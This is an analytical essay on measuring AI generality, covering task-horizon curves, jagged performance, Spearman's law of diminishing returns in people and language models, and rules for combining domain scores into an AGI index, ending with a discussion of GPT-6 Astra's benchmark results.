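According to Mineault and colleagues, Ord suggests that an agent has the same risk of failing at every stage of a task. Its chance of success then has a kind of half-life, halving each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent with a 1% risk of failing per minute has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes, meaning that it completes half of tasks that long, and it completes a quarter of tasks twice as long. Its 80% horizon is 22 minutes. For any constant risk, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

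Mineault and colleagues checked this ratio against METR's data. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had ratios of about 0.3, as Ord's model predicts, but from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview the ratio has been about 0.2. Over the same period, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from four minutes to 16 hours. This suggests that the curves have moved towards longer tasks but kept roughly the same shape. However, the figures for Opus 4.5 in the table above give a ratio of only 0.09, so the pattern may depend on the model or on the version of the suite.

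To describe these curves, the researchers add one number, *k*, to the half-life formula. Where *t* is the length of the task and *t*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, it can be written as

success = 0.5^((*t*/*t*₅₀)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 the risk is constant, and with a smaller *k* it falls as the task goes on. The next table shows what their estimates of *k* would mean for three agents, each with a 50% horizon of one hour.

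| Agent | 1 min | 10 min | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, *k* = 1 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 6% | Under 0.01% |
| Models since GPT-4, *k* = 0.68 | 96% | 81% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| People, *k* = 0.36 | 85% | 70% | 50% | 32% | 15% |

Mineault and colleagues regard a risk of failure that falls as a task goes on as an advantage. People can learn during a task, notice that an approach isn't working and recover from mistakes, and the researchers suggest that the more extensive training introduced with GPT-4 gave models some of this ability.

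But a lower *k* also means a flatter curve. The gap between the two horizons is 1.6 doublings for a constant risk, 2.3 for recent models and 4.6 for people. By this measure, people would be the least general of the three, because they fail many short tasks even though they complete some very long ones. The researchers instead compare curves with the same 80% horizon, where a lower *k* means more success on longer tasks. Both comparisons are valid, but the first measures the spread between horizons and the second measures success on longer tasks.

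The human curve is also the least certain. It rests on two figures from METR's data: a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes and a success rate of about 20% at 16 hours. The formula then implies an 80% horizon of under four minutes, but it is hard to believe that skilled people who are trying would fail a fifth of four-minute tasks. The data also combine people with different limits, which flattens the curve.

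A similar problem affects the models. Suppose an agent has a constant risk of failure in every subject, but its half-life is ten minutes in half of the subjects and four hours in the rest. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 34 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, a ratio of 0.2. That matches the ratio for models since GPT-4, although this agent never recovers from a mistake. The change in the ratio could therefore mean that models have become better at correcting themselves, or that their skills have become more uneven. Separate curves for each type of task would help distinguish these explanations.

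### Why performance is uneven

Researchers often call this uneven performance "jagged", but some of it may be due to chance. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of language models for as many ideas as possible on each of 155 open-ended science questions, and stopped when an idea was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. GPT-4o averaged about 10 ideas per question, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning averaged between 31 and 35. The stronger models also varied far more from question to question, which the researchers took as a sign of jaggedness.

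We would expect a wide range even if every question suited a model equally well. If the chance of stopping is the same after each idea, the standard deviation of the number of ideas is slightly larger than the mean (10.5 for a mean of 10, and 35.5 for a mean of 35). The differences between fields are better evidence that some questions suit a model more than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but less well in nanoscience. Combinations of models also beat every individual model, which suggests that the models have different strengths, though some combinations also used more computing power.

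Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a mathematical account of how such unevenness could arise. In his model, an AI system knows the right answers at scattered points in a space of possible questions, and works out everything else from the nearest points on either side. For a question at *x*, between known points at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

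The error in the middle of a gap is 0.5 when the gap is 2 units wide and 2 when it is 8 units wide. Two questions that look alike can therefore get answers of very different quality if one is close to a known point and the other is far from any.

Users also encounter wide gaps more often than the average gap width suggests. If half the gaps are 2 units wide and half are 8, the average width is 5. But the wide gaps take up 80% of the space, so a random question falls in a gap that is 6.8 units wide on average. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap and improves all the answers, but the wide gaps still take up 80% of the space. This would explain why users keep finding surprising failures in systems whose average scores have risen.

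The result depends on questions being spread evenly. If people mostly ask about common subjects, where training data is plentiful, they will meet the gaps less often than the model predicts. Gans supports the model with other people's experiments. In one, AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made them worse at others that seemed similar. These experiments show that performance is uneven, but they don't test whether scattered knowledge is the cause.

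Some other evidence fits the simplest version of his model poorly. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that failures were strongly connected to how hard people find a question, which would not happen if the gaps were placed randomly. Random gaps would also make different companies' models fail in different places, but in the medical genetics test, models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* attributes this to shared associations or overlapping training data, which it could not distinguish. His model would fit better if developers' training data had the same gaps, and if those gaps were wider in subjects that people also find hard.

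Developers' choices may contribute too. Zhou and colleagues (2024) suggest that larger collections of training text contain more difficult examples, which may crowd out simple ones, and that training with human feedback has often penalised answers that sound uncertain. They have evidence that training affects avoidance, because LLaMA and BLOOM models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers after further training. Their explanation for the errors on easy questions is more speculative.

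Mineault and colleagues think the main cause is that some mental processes leave few traces in the text that models learn from. An article shows its writer's conclusions but rarely shows when the writer noticed a mistake and changed plans. For this reason, they expect models to be weak in several abilities, including monitoring their own thinking, adapting to new rules, lifelong learning and understanding other people.

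Part of their evidence comes from the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used when they released Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Few of these tested the abilities on the list. But the researchers classified the benchmarks with an existing scheme whose lowest tier contains abilities that AI research has "rarely explored", so this result is unsurprising. They also found that large brain-imaging data sets mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. The coverage of these data sets can't explain why language models are good at language, because developers don't train them on brain scans, but the same abilities may be easy to measure in both people and machines.

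Scores on the third version of ARC-AGI rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months on the same harness. They cite the ARC-AGI benchmarks as evidence that models struggle to adapt to unfamiliar rules, so this progress also counts against the stronger form of their argument.

A direct test would be to supply the missing information and see whether the weaknesses shrink. Mineault and colleagues propose recording people's eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity while they work on tasks that need these abilities, and training models on the recordings. They suggest about 500 hours as a first milestone. If a model trained on this data improved at noticing its own mistakes, and an otherwise identical model trained on the same amount of ordinary data didn't, that would be good evidence that the lack of this information was a cause.

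## Whether generality falls as capability rises

Stronger systems might become less general, because later gains in ability could come from skills that help with only a few tasks. Psychologists have debated a similar idea, Spearman's law of diminishing returns, since the 1920s. According to this law, scores on different tests correlate less strongly among more able people, so the general factor explains less of the variation in their scores. The law is about differences within groups of people, so it doesn't settle whether a single agent becomes less general as it becomes more capable.

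Suppose three early models score 20, 50 and 80 on mathematics and 30, 50 and 70 on coding. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. Three later models score 95, 93 and 94 on mathematics and 93, 95 and 94 on coding. The correlation is now −1, so there is no longer any sign of a factor that raises both scores. But the later models are more even across the two tests on average. Their two scores differ by at most 2 points, while two of the early models have a gap of 10.

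### Spearman's finding in people

Spearman compared typically developing children with children who had special educational needs. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) reports that the mean correlation between tests was 0.78 among the children with special educational needs, the low-ability group, and 0.47 among the typically developing children. At a correlation of 0.78, one test score accounts for 61% of the variation in another, compared with 22% at 0.47.

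Spearman borrowed his explanation from economics, where adding more of one input eventually brings smaller gains. He thought of the general factor, *g*, as mental energy, and argued that a person who already has plenty of it benefits less from more. He also thought hard problems require a combination of skills, so the people able to attempt them differ in those skills as well as in *g*.

Detterman and Daniel (1989) found the same pattern and explained it differently. They proposed that if a central process works badly, it holds back everything that depends on it, much as a slow processor slows down every program on a computer. A person with such a deficit does about equally badly on all tests, while people without one can be good at some things and worse at others.

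Later studies often found a smaller difference than Spearman's. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) describes one such study, in which researchers divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by verbal reasoning score. The first component of seven other tests explained 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If all pairs of tests correlated equally, the correlations would be 0.34 for the low scorers and 0.26 for the high scorers.

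The best evidence for the law is *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017), which covers 408 studies published over a century. Correlations between tests fell as ability rose, and the effect was nearly constant over the whole period. But Sorjonen and colleagues point out that most studies supporting the law split people into ability groups and compared the groups' correlations. The way researchers form the groups can itself create a difference in correlations, and combining studies that share this flaw doesn't remove it.

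Not every study that splits people by ability supports the law. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component explained more variance in the low-ability group at every age, but the difference was too small to rule out chance except at age 7, mainly among girls.

Newer methods fit one model to everyone and let the link between *g* and each test become stronger or weaker as *g* rises. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) cites an estimate that a study using them needs at least 1,450 people to have a good chance of detecting the effect. It describes the evidence for the law as relatively consistent, but Sorjonen and colleagues say that studies using the newer methods have not supported it consistently.

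*Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* suggests that, if the law is right, *g* would matter more for school achievement among less able students, while specific abilities such as working memory would matter more among more able students.

### Other causes of the same pattern

Abler people may find many test questions so easy that they can answer them mechanically. Their scores would then depend less on whatever general ability they use on hard problems. Fogarty and Stankov (1995) tested this by giving harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the less able group. The law no longer held, and the abler group's scores correlated more strongly with one another. Hernández-Orallo adds that the harder problems must not depend on special knowledge. For example, a number series based on the Fibonacci sequence mostly tests whether a person has seen that sequence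 before.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen pointed out in 1998 that abler groups usually vary less than less able ones. Correlations depend on how much people differ. Height predicts reach well among adults in general, but poorly among people who are all between 180 and 182 cm tall. A standard formula gives the size of this effect, which statisticians call range restriction:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

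Here *r* is the correlation between two tests in the more varied group, *r*′ is the correlation in the narrower group, and *u* is the narrower group's standard deviation on the first test divided by the more varied group's. The formula assumes that the narrower group was selected by its scores on the first test, and that scores on the second test are linearly related to scores on the first, with the same scatter at every level.

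A difference in variance could reduce Spearman's 0.78 to 0.47 only if the normal group's standard deviation were just 43% of the low-ability group's. For the Irish result, the high scorers' standard deviation would need to be about 73% of the low scorers'. Differences in variance could therefore explain the modest effects in later studies more easily than Spearman's large one.

Some people score badly because of a factor such as illness, low motivation or trouble with the language. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) simulated the effect of such a factor on test scores and reproduced the pattern of the law. Suppose two tests are uncorrelated among healthy people, and illness lowers a person's score on both by two standard deviations. In a group where half the people are ill, the tests correlate at 0.5. Low-scoring groups usually contain more people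 who were ill, which can make their test scores correlate more strongly.

The newer methods have problems too. They test for two signs of the law: a longer tail of low *g* scores than of high ones, and more variation that *g* doesn't explain among people with high *g*. Sorjonen and colleagues looked for both signs in data on intelligence tests, reaction times, Olympic decathlons and incomes. When people with higher average scores also had more even scores, the first sign became more likely and the second less likely. The reverse happened when they had less even scores. A test that is too easy can make high scorers' results more even, because scores bunch up near the maximum. Only about 1% of the subsamples, weighted by size, showed both signs clearly, so the law may be hard to confirm even if it is true.

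### Game-playing and randomly generated programs

Hernández-Orallo looked for the law in AI systems, where researchers have more control over the agents and the tasks. His first data came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played 49 unfamiliar games with five levels each. He treated each of the 245 levels as a separate task. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, so success at one task only weakly predicted success at another.

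The true figure may be somewhat higher. On some tasks every program failed completely, and a correlation can't be calculated when all the results are the same, so he added tiny random numbers to the results. These numbers are unrelated to anything else, so they pull the average correlation toward zero.

He then ranked the programs by average score and compared the correlations in weaker and stronger groups. He found no clear trend. Some of the fitted lines slope slightly downward, and a few of those slopes have margins of error that exclude zero, but the groups overlap too much for those margins to be very reliable. For example, the weakest 20 programs and the strongest 20 share 17 members.

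Following the idea behind Fogarty and Stankov's experiment, he also gave stronger groups harder tasks. The competition's level numbers had almost no relation to success, so he measured difficulty by the programs' failure rates instead. Two of the six fitted lines then sloped upward by more than their margins of error, and none clearly sloped downward. The five strongest programs had a correlation of about 0.13 on the hardest 53 tasks, one of the highest he found.

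His second experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and he used each one as a task. An agent occupied one of 21 cells, saw the two neighbouring cells, and could move or change the cell it was in. It earned rewards for having 1s nearby. The agents were 400 short, randomly generated programs.

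The average correlation was 0.125, and it fell slightly among more capable agents in some comparisons. But an agent that wrote 1s wherever it went would do well under most rules, which could account for the whole correlation. Hernández-Orallo therefore reversed the reward for half the tasks, so that agents had to collect 0s, and let the agents see their rewards. The correlation dropped to 0.004. When he again matched harder tasks to more capable agents, the correlation rose very slightly with capability.

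Neither experiment supports the law, but neither is a strong test of it. If tasks hardly correlate in the whole population, there is hardly any general factor to weaken. Hernández-Orallo similarly says that agents this weak may have nothing to saturate yet. He suggests that the opposite law may hold for AI, with stronger correlations among more capable agents as long as the tasks are hard enough for them, but he doesn't claim that his results establish this.

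He also found that the variance of the agents' average scores often rose and fell with the correlations, and connected this with Jensen's argument. But the match is partly due to arithmetic. Agents' averages differ more when tasks are correlated, because each agent's good and bad results then tend to cancel out less. Each task's scores had a variance of 1, so the variance of the averages had to be almost equal to the mean correlation. That variance was 0.110 in the games and 0.128 in the first version of the automata.

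A small variance in average scores can therefore be a result of weak correlations as well as a cause. To test Jensen's explanation, researchers need to compare how much the groups vary on each individual test.

### Whether more capable individuals are less general

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues asked in 2021 whether individual agents with higher capability have lower normalised generality, which would show up as a negative correlation between the two.

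| Test | Agents | Correlation between generality and capability |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 8 groups of people, macaques and networks | 0.92 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.32 |
| Computer chess, 2015 | 9 programs | 0.32 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | 0.16 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.14 |
| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | 0.13 |
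| Iris flowers, decision-tree scale | 419 programs | 0.11 |
| Computer chess, 2005 | 12 programs | 0.09 |
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.03 |
| General video games | 23 programs | 0.02 |
| Atari games, human reference | 23 AI systems, human reference | −0.01 |
| Atari games, ranks | 23 AI systems, human reference | −0.17 |
| Iris flowers, similarity scale | 419 programs | −0.32 |

Eleven of the 13 correlations are between −0.17 and 0.32, and ten are positive. The two most negative ones are closer to zero or positive when the same agents are measured on another difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the law when it is restated in terms of individual generality, and if anything suggest the opposite.

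The highest correlation, 0.92 for object recognition, is weak evidence for a positive relationship. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say their experimental setting may have caused it, because the range of difficulty was small and each result averaged many trials. On such a test, a better subject's curve usually drops steeply near the end, which raises generality.

Guessing between two pictures could have a similar effect. Suppose one subject gets 60% of the easiest images right, another gets 100%, and both fall steadily to 50% on the hardest. The second subject does better on the easier images, which gives it both more capability and a steeper curve. Its normalised generality is 0.44, compared with 0.07 for the first (using the version of the formula without the square root). If nobody can do better than guess on the hardest images, subjects can differ only on the easier ones, so capability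 and generality tend to rise together.

Many of the other correlations are too uncertain to rule out a substantial fall. With ten rats, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The range is much narrower for the 496 people who solved mazes, from about −0.06 to 0.12. But with only 23 mazes each, their measured generality may be mostly luck, and luck in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero. The data count against a strong, universal decline, but they don't show that generality and capability are unrelated.

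### A weaker general factor among newer language models

In April 2026, Krakauer applied the population question to language models. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. He compared periods using the 22 models with scores on all four of MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (coding).

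| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to how companies built models at the time. They were all training larger models on more data, so the models improved at everything at once. Later, companies began to specialise, for example by training models to write code, use tools or reason at length before answering. He takes the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign of growing specialisation.

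The last group is too small to support this on its own. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. With three models it would explain about 72%, so we can learn little from the figure for the first period either. Krakauer says he can't run a significance test on a group of four, and that the group's apparent second factor only describes the data.

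He puts more weight on the two middle periods, which each cover seven models. With a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), the first component explained 92% of the variance in the earlier period and 77% in the later one. The general factor is stronger than we would expect by chance in both periods, but the difference between them is less certain. If the true correlations had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur roughly one time in five.

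When he instead adds models one at a time in order of release and recalculates after each, the first component always explains more than 90% of the variance on the four benchmarks. It peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. He argues that this method hides the recent decline because the early models stay in the group. The objection is fair, since pooling weak old models with strong new ones makes every benchmark correlate. The pooled result doesn't rule out a decline, but it does show that one factor still describes the whole collection well.

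Krakauer also tries to remove the effect of time by subtracting from each score what he would expect from the model's release date. The first component then explains 77% of the variance on the five benchmarks instead of 90%. This matches the figure for the later of the two middle periods, which he takes as confirmation. But the calculation also removes much of the variation between models, since release dates account for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. We would expect weaker correlations after removing so much of what the benchmarks have in common, whether or not models had become more specialised.

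### Trade-offs that come from the calculation

After removing the general factor, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative. For example, models that did better on GPQA Diamond than their general level predicts tended to do worse than predicted on GSM8K. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, abilities trade off against each other.

Most of this negative pattern follows from arithmetic. If we subtract each model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks that vary equally, the remainders have a mean correlation of −0.25, even if no ability interferes with another. The first component is close to an average here because it weights the benchmarks nearly equally, and Krakauer reports a mean correlation of −0.24.

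MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59 after he removes the general factor, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. The arithmetic doesn't determine which benchmarks stay correlated, so these pairings suggest that some models are relatively better at difficult reasoning and others at routine calculation and coding. They don't show that a model lost one ability by gaining the other.

Krakauer also finds that adding a single model, DeepSeek V3, to the group shifts the weights of the benchmarks in the first component. He describes this as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. But the angle between the old and new weights is only 6.4 degrees (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical), and the ranking of most models would hardly change.

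Specialised abilities can also grow without the general factor weakening. Bardach and colleagues followed 17,979 children in the United States from the start of kindergarten to fifth grade, testing their working memory and their skills in subjects such as mathematics and reading. Test scores depended on general intelligence about as much at the end as at the beginning, but scores on most of the tests came to depend more on abilities specific to one subject. So evidence that AI models have developed special strengths isn't enough to show that their general factor has weakened.

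### Whether narrower scores could explain the fall

Jensen's point about variance applies to language models too. Once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, their scores can't differ much. Krakauer calls such a benchmark saturated and notes that it becomes useless for this kind of analysis. His fitted curve for MMLU, for example, levels off at 94%, so strong models can differ by only a few points.

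The range-restriction formula shows how much this could matter when applied to the mean correlation of 0.90 from March 2023 to March 2024.

| Standard deviation compared with the earlier group | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.72 |
| A quarter | 0.46 |
| 23% | 0.43 |

Halving the standard deviation gives (0.90 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.25) = 0.45 / 0.627 = 0.72, almost the same as the 0.73 that Krakauer found for April to September 2024. The standard deviation would have to shrink to 23% of its earlier value to produce the last period's 0.43 on its own.

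The formula treats the models as selected on one benchmark, but scores have probably narrowed on every benchmark. Suppose instead that the models become more alike in the ability common to all the benchmarks, while the variation specific to each benchmark stays the same. The correlation then falls to 0.43 when the standard deviation on each benchmark is about 42% of its original value, which is less narrowing than the formula requires.

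The models' overall scores suggest that the range narrowed somewhat. Krakauer scores the models from 0 (weakest) to 100 (strongest). The period with the highest correlations includes Llama 2 70B Chat, at 0, and GPT-4, at 58. He mentions o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 from the last period, both at 100. But his table of periods doesn't include the standard deviation on each benchmark, so we can't tell whether the range shrank enough.

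The fall in correlation may therefore come from the narrower range of scores, from companies specialising as Krakauer describes, or from both. The high correlation in the earlier period may likewise come from a wide range of scores, since a group spanning Llama 2 to GPT-4 would produce strong correlations even if the models had somewhat different strengths.

Even a real fall wouldn't show that any single model became less general, because Krakauer's data contain only one score per model for each benchmark, and generality depends on which questions the model got wrong.

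### What data would decide each question

Researchers could test whether the general factor has weakened by comparing models from different periods with a similar range of ability, using benchmarks that are still hard for all of them. They would need more models than Krakauer had. If the mean correlation really fell from 0.90 to 0.73, they would need a little over thirty models in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

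With enough early models, researchers could also test the effect of range restriction directly. They would pick a subset of early models whose scores vary as little as those of the later ones, and recalculate the correlation. If it dropped to the later models' level, range restriction could explain the decline without specialisation. If it stayed well above that level, specialisation would be a more likely explanation.

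Researchers need a similar comparison to answer the question about people. They would give each ability group problems suited to its level, as Fogarty and Stankov did, and check that scores on each test vary by about the same amount within each group. They would also repeat the tests on another day to find the people whose low scores came from illness or lack of effort. If correlations were still weaker in the more able group, most of the alternative explanations would no longer apply.

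For a single AI system, the number of other systems doesn't matter. Researchers would need its results on individual items whose difficulties were set in advance, ranging from items it always solves to items it always fails. They could then compare its spread with those of the same developer's earlier models. If the spread grew with each new model, that would be evidence that generality was falling, provided the growth also appeared on other reasonable scales and didn't depend on measuring task length in minutes instead of doublings.

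Correlations between benchmarks could weaken while each model's spread stayed the same or shrank. Models would then be growing less alike without becoming less general. Users would have more reason to compare models before choosing one for a particular job, but no more reason to worry about failures on easy tasks.

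## How to score progress toward AGI

If breadth and reach can vary independently, a measure of progress toward AGI has to include both, and a single average can't do that. For example, a system that scores 57 out of 100 in each of ten domains has the same average as one that scores 95 in six domains and 0 in the other four. That average is also GPT-5's total on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Judged by their averages alone, the two systems would seem equally close to AGI, although the second can do nothing in four domains.

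### What each way of combining scores assumes

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is one of several ways to turn ten scores into one. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root of the product, so one zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which gives even more weight to low scores. Taking the minimum keeps only the lowest score.

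| Rule | Even system | Uneven system | How far an 80 can fall if a 10 rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 | To 70 |
| Geometric mean | 57 | 0 | To 40 |
| Harmonic mean | 57 | 0 | To 16 |
| Minimum | 57 | 0 | To 10 |

The last column shows how far a system's score could fall from 80 in one domain without lowering its total, if its score in its weakest domain rose from 10 to 20. The arithmetic mean counts ten points the same in any domain, while under the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another.

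The stricter rules let a small gain in a weak domain make up for a much larger loss in a strong one, though people often say that these rules don't let strengths make up for weaknesses. For example, a system's harmonic mean would stay the same if its score fell from 80 to 16 in reasoning and rose from 10 to 20 in recognising music.

The best rule depends on how many domains a typical task needs. Suppose each task needs a random selection of domains, a domain score is the chance of handling that domain's part of a task, and success on one part is independent of success on the others.

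| Domains needed | Tasks the even system completes | Tasks the uneven system completes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 32% | 30% |
| 3 | 19% | 14% |
| 5 | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0% |

If each task needs one domain, the arithmetic mean is exactly right, and if each needs two, the two systems still hardly differ. The uneven system fails every task that needs seven or more domains, but the even system completes only about 2% of tasks that need seven. A score of 57 against 0 therefore exaggerates how much more useful the even system is. But real tasks don't draw on domains at random. Almost any long project needs memory, for example, so a system without it could do much worse than the table suggests.

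### Averaging over a range of means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids having to choose one mean by using a whole family of them. For domain scores *s*, the formula is

AGI*ₚ* = (average of *s^p*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* becomes very negative. Fourati's score averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The even system gets 57 and the uneven one about 15.

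He applied this to the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for two OpenAI models, both now old. His average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total given earlier.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one holds back the whole system. He cites research on people in which limits on working memory or processing speed held back reasoning. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories and still got full marks in mathematics and 70% in reasoning, so its poor memory did not hold back everything else. Poor memory would probably matter more in work that lasts for weeks.

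GPT-5's zero for memory should make its geometric mean 0, but Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. The result depends on the number chosen. One millionth of full marks gives his figure of 16, while one thousandth would give 31 and one hundredth would give 39, although nobody could tell these levels of ability apart in a test.

Fourati's final score depends less on the floor, and would be about 22 without one. But it rises sharply with small improvements from zero. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 1%, its overall score would jump from 22 to about 36. With 30% for memory, it would reach about 54, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60. He simulated the rise to 30% and takes the large gain as a sign that fixing the weakest ability matters most. However, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get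 only 36, the same as a system that scored 36 in everything.

The score also depends on the range of *p*. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would double GPT-5's score to about 44 but leave the even system's at 57.

Dividing the domains more finely lowers the scores further. When Fourati combined the parts of each domain with a geometric mean, GPT-5's score for reasoning fell from 70% to 5%, because it had scored zero on adapting to changing rules. He concludes that even 24% is optimistic. But people also score zero on some parts, and an educated adult who has forgotten all their calculus would get almost nothing for mathematics by this method.

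Fourati supports his scores by comparing them with benchmark results. GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than its average to the roughly 18% and 10% that two versions of the model achieved on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, since the share of puzzles solved and a combined score for human abilities have different units, and almost any low number will match some benchmark. Fourati doesn't claim that one number is enough, and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside his score.

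### An index, a profile or a pair

| What researchers report | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One index | Changes in the overall level | Which abilities changed, and whether easy failures remain |
| A profile of domains | A domain where the system is weak | Failures on easy items within a domain |
| Capability and generality | Failures far below the system's limit | Which subjects those failures come from |

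An index can rise while a system fails just as often on easy tasks. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 20, suppose an older model solves 80% of the items up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, and a newer one solves 80% of the items up to 10 and nothing harder. If the items are spread evenly over the scale, the average score doubles from 20% to 40%, but both models still fail one in five of the easiest items. Reporting generality alongside capability exposes the problem, because capability rises from 4 to 8 but spread also rises from 2 to 4, which halves generality. The Epoch Capabilities Index could not expose it, because it fits only one capability number to each model's benchmark results.

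Generality is just as misleading without capability. An agent that solves only trivial items can have perfect generality. The raw formula also gives perfect generality to an agent that solves nothing, because its curve has no area and no spread. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore plot capability on one axis and spread on the other.

The pair doesn't always distinguish the two systems in the ten-domain example. The even system's normalised generality is +1 if its score of 57 means that it solves everything in the easiest 57% of each domain's difficulty range, but 0 if it solves a random 57% of items at every difficulty. The uneven system also gets 0 if it solves 95% of items at every difficulty in six domains and none in the other four. Only a profile would then show that the uneven system fails completely in some domains.

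With a profile, nobody has to decide how much each domain counts, but the profile often doesn't show which of two systems is ahead. If two systems' scores were unrelated, one would beat the other in all ten domains only about once in 500 comparisons.

Burnell and colleagues also want each score in a profile to come with its uncertainty. Tasks may be badly written or measure the wrong faculty, and a model may give very different results when it repeats a task. This uncertainty matters when a system has to meet a standard in every domain. Suppose a system is truly at the 60th percentile of people in all ten faculties, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. It would score above the median in all ten only about 18% of the time.

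Researchers could combine the methods by reporting capability and spread for each domain, along with the success rate on the easiest items. The results would be harder to put in a headline, but they would show all the differences in these examples.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked if he was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He also said the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Brockman believed the model met the bar for AGI, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term"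 days earlier.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's launch materials did not claim AGI. Under the company's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at most work that has economic value. This implies a scoring rule, which is to measure the share of such work at which a system beats people and check whether it exceeds half.

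This rule can favour the uneven system. If each of the ten domains represented a tenth of all valuable work and people scored 60 in each, the uneven system would beat people at 60% of the work, while the even system would beat them at none of it. ARC Prize's definition, which covers any skill that a human can acquire, is more like judging a system by its lowest score, because a single skill that people can learn and the system can't would rule out AGI.

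Astra's published results were uneven.

| Test | What it measures | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building software exploits | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating multi-step workflows | 41.4% |

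With the higher ARC-AGI-3 score, the six results have an arithmetic mean of 79, a geometric mean of 75 and a minimum of 41. With the lower score, the two means fall to 72 and 69. None of these figures measures the distance to AGI, because the tests are only a selection and most of the scores have no human result for comparison. People might fail many of the AutomationBench workflows too.

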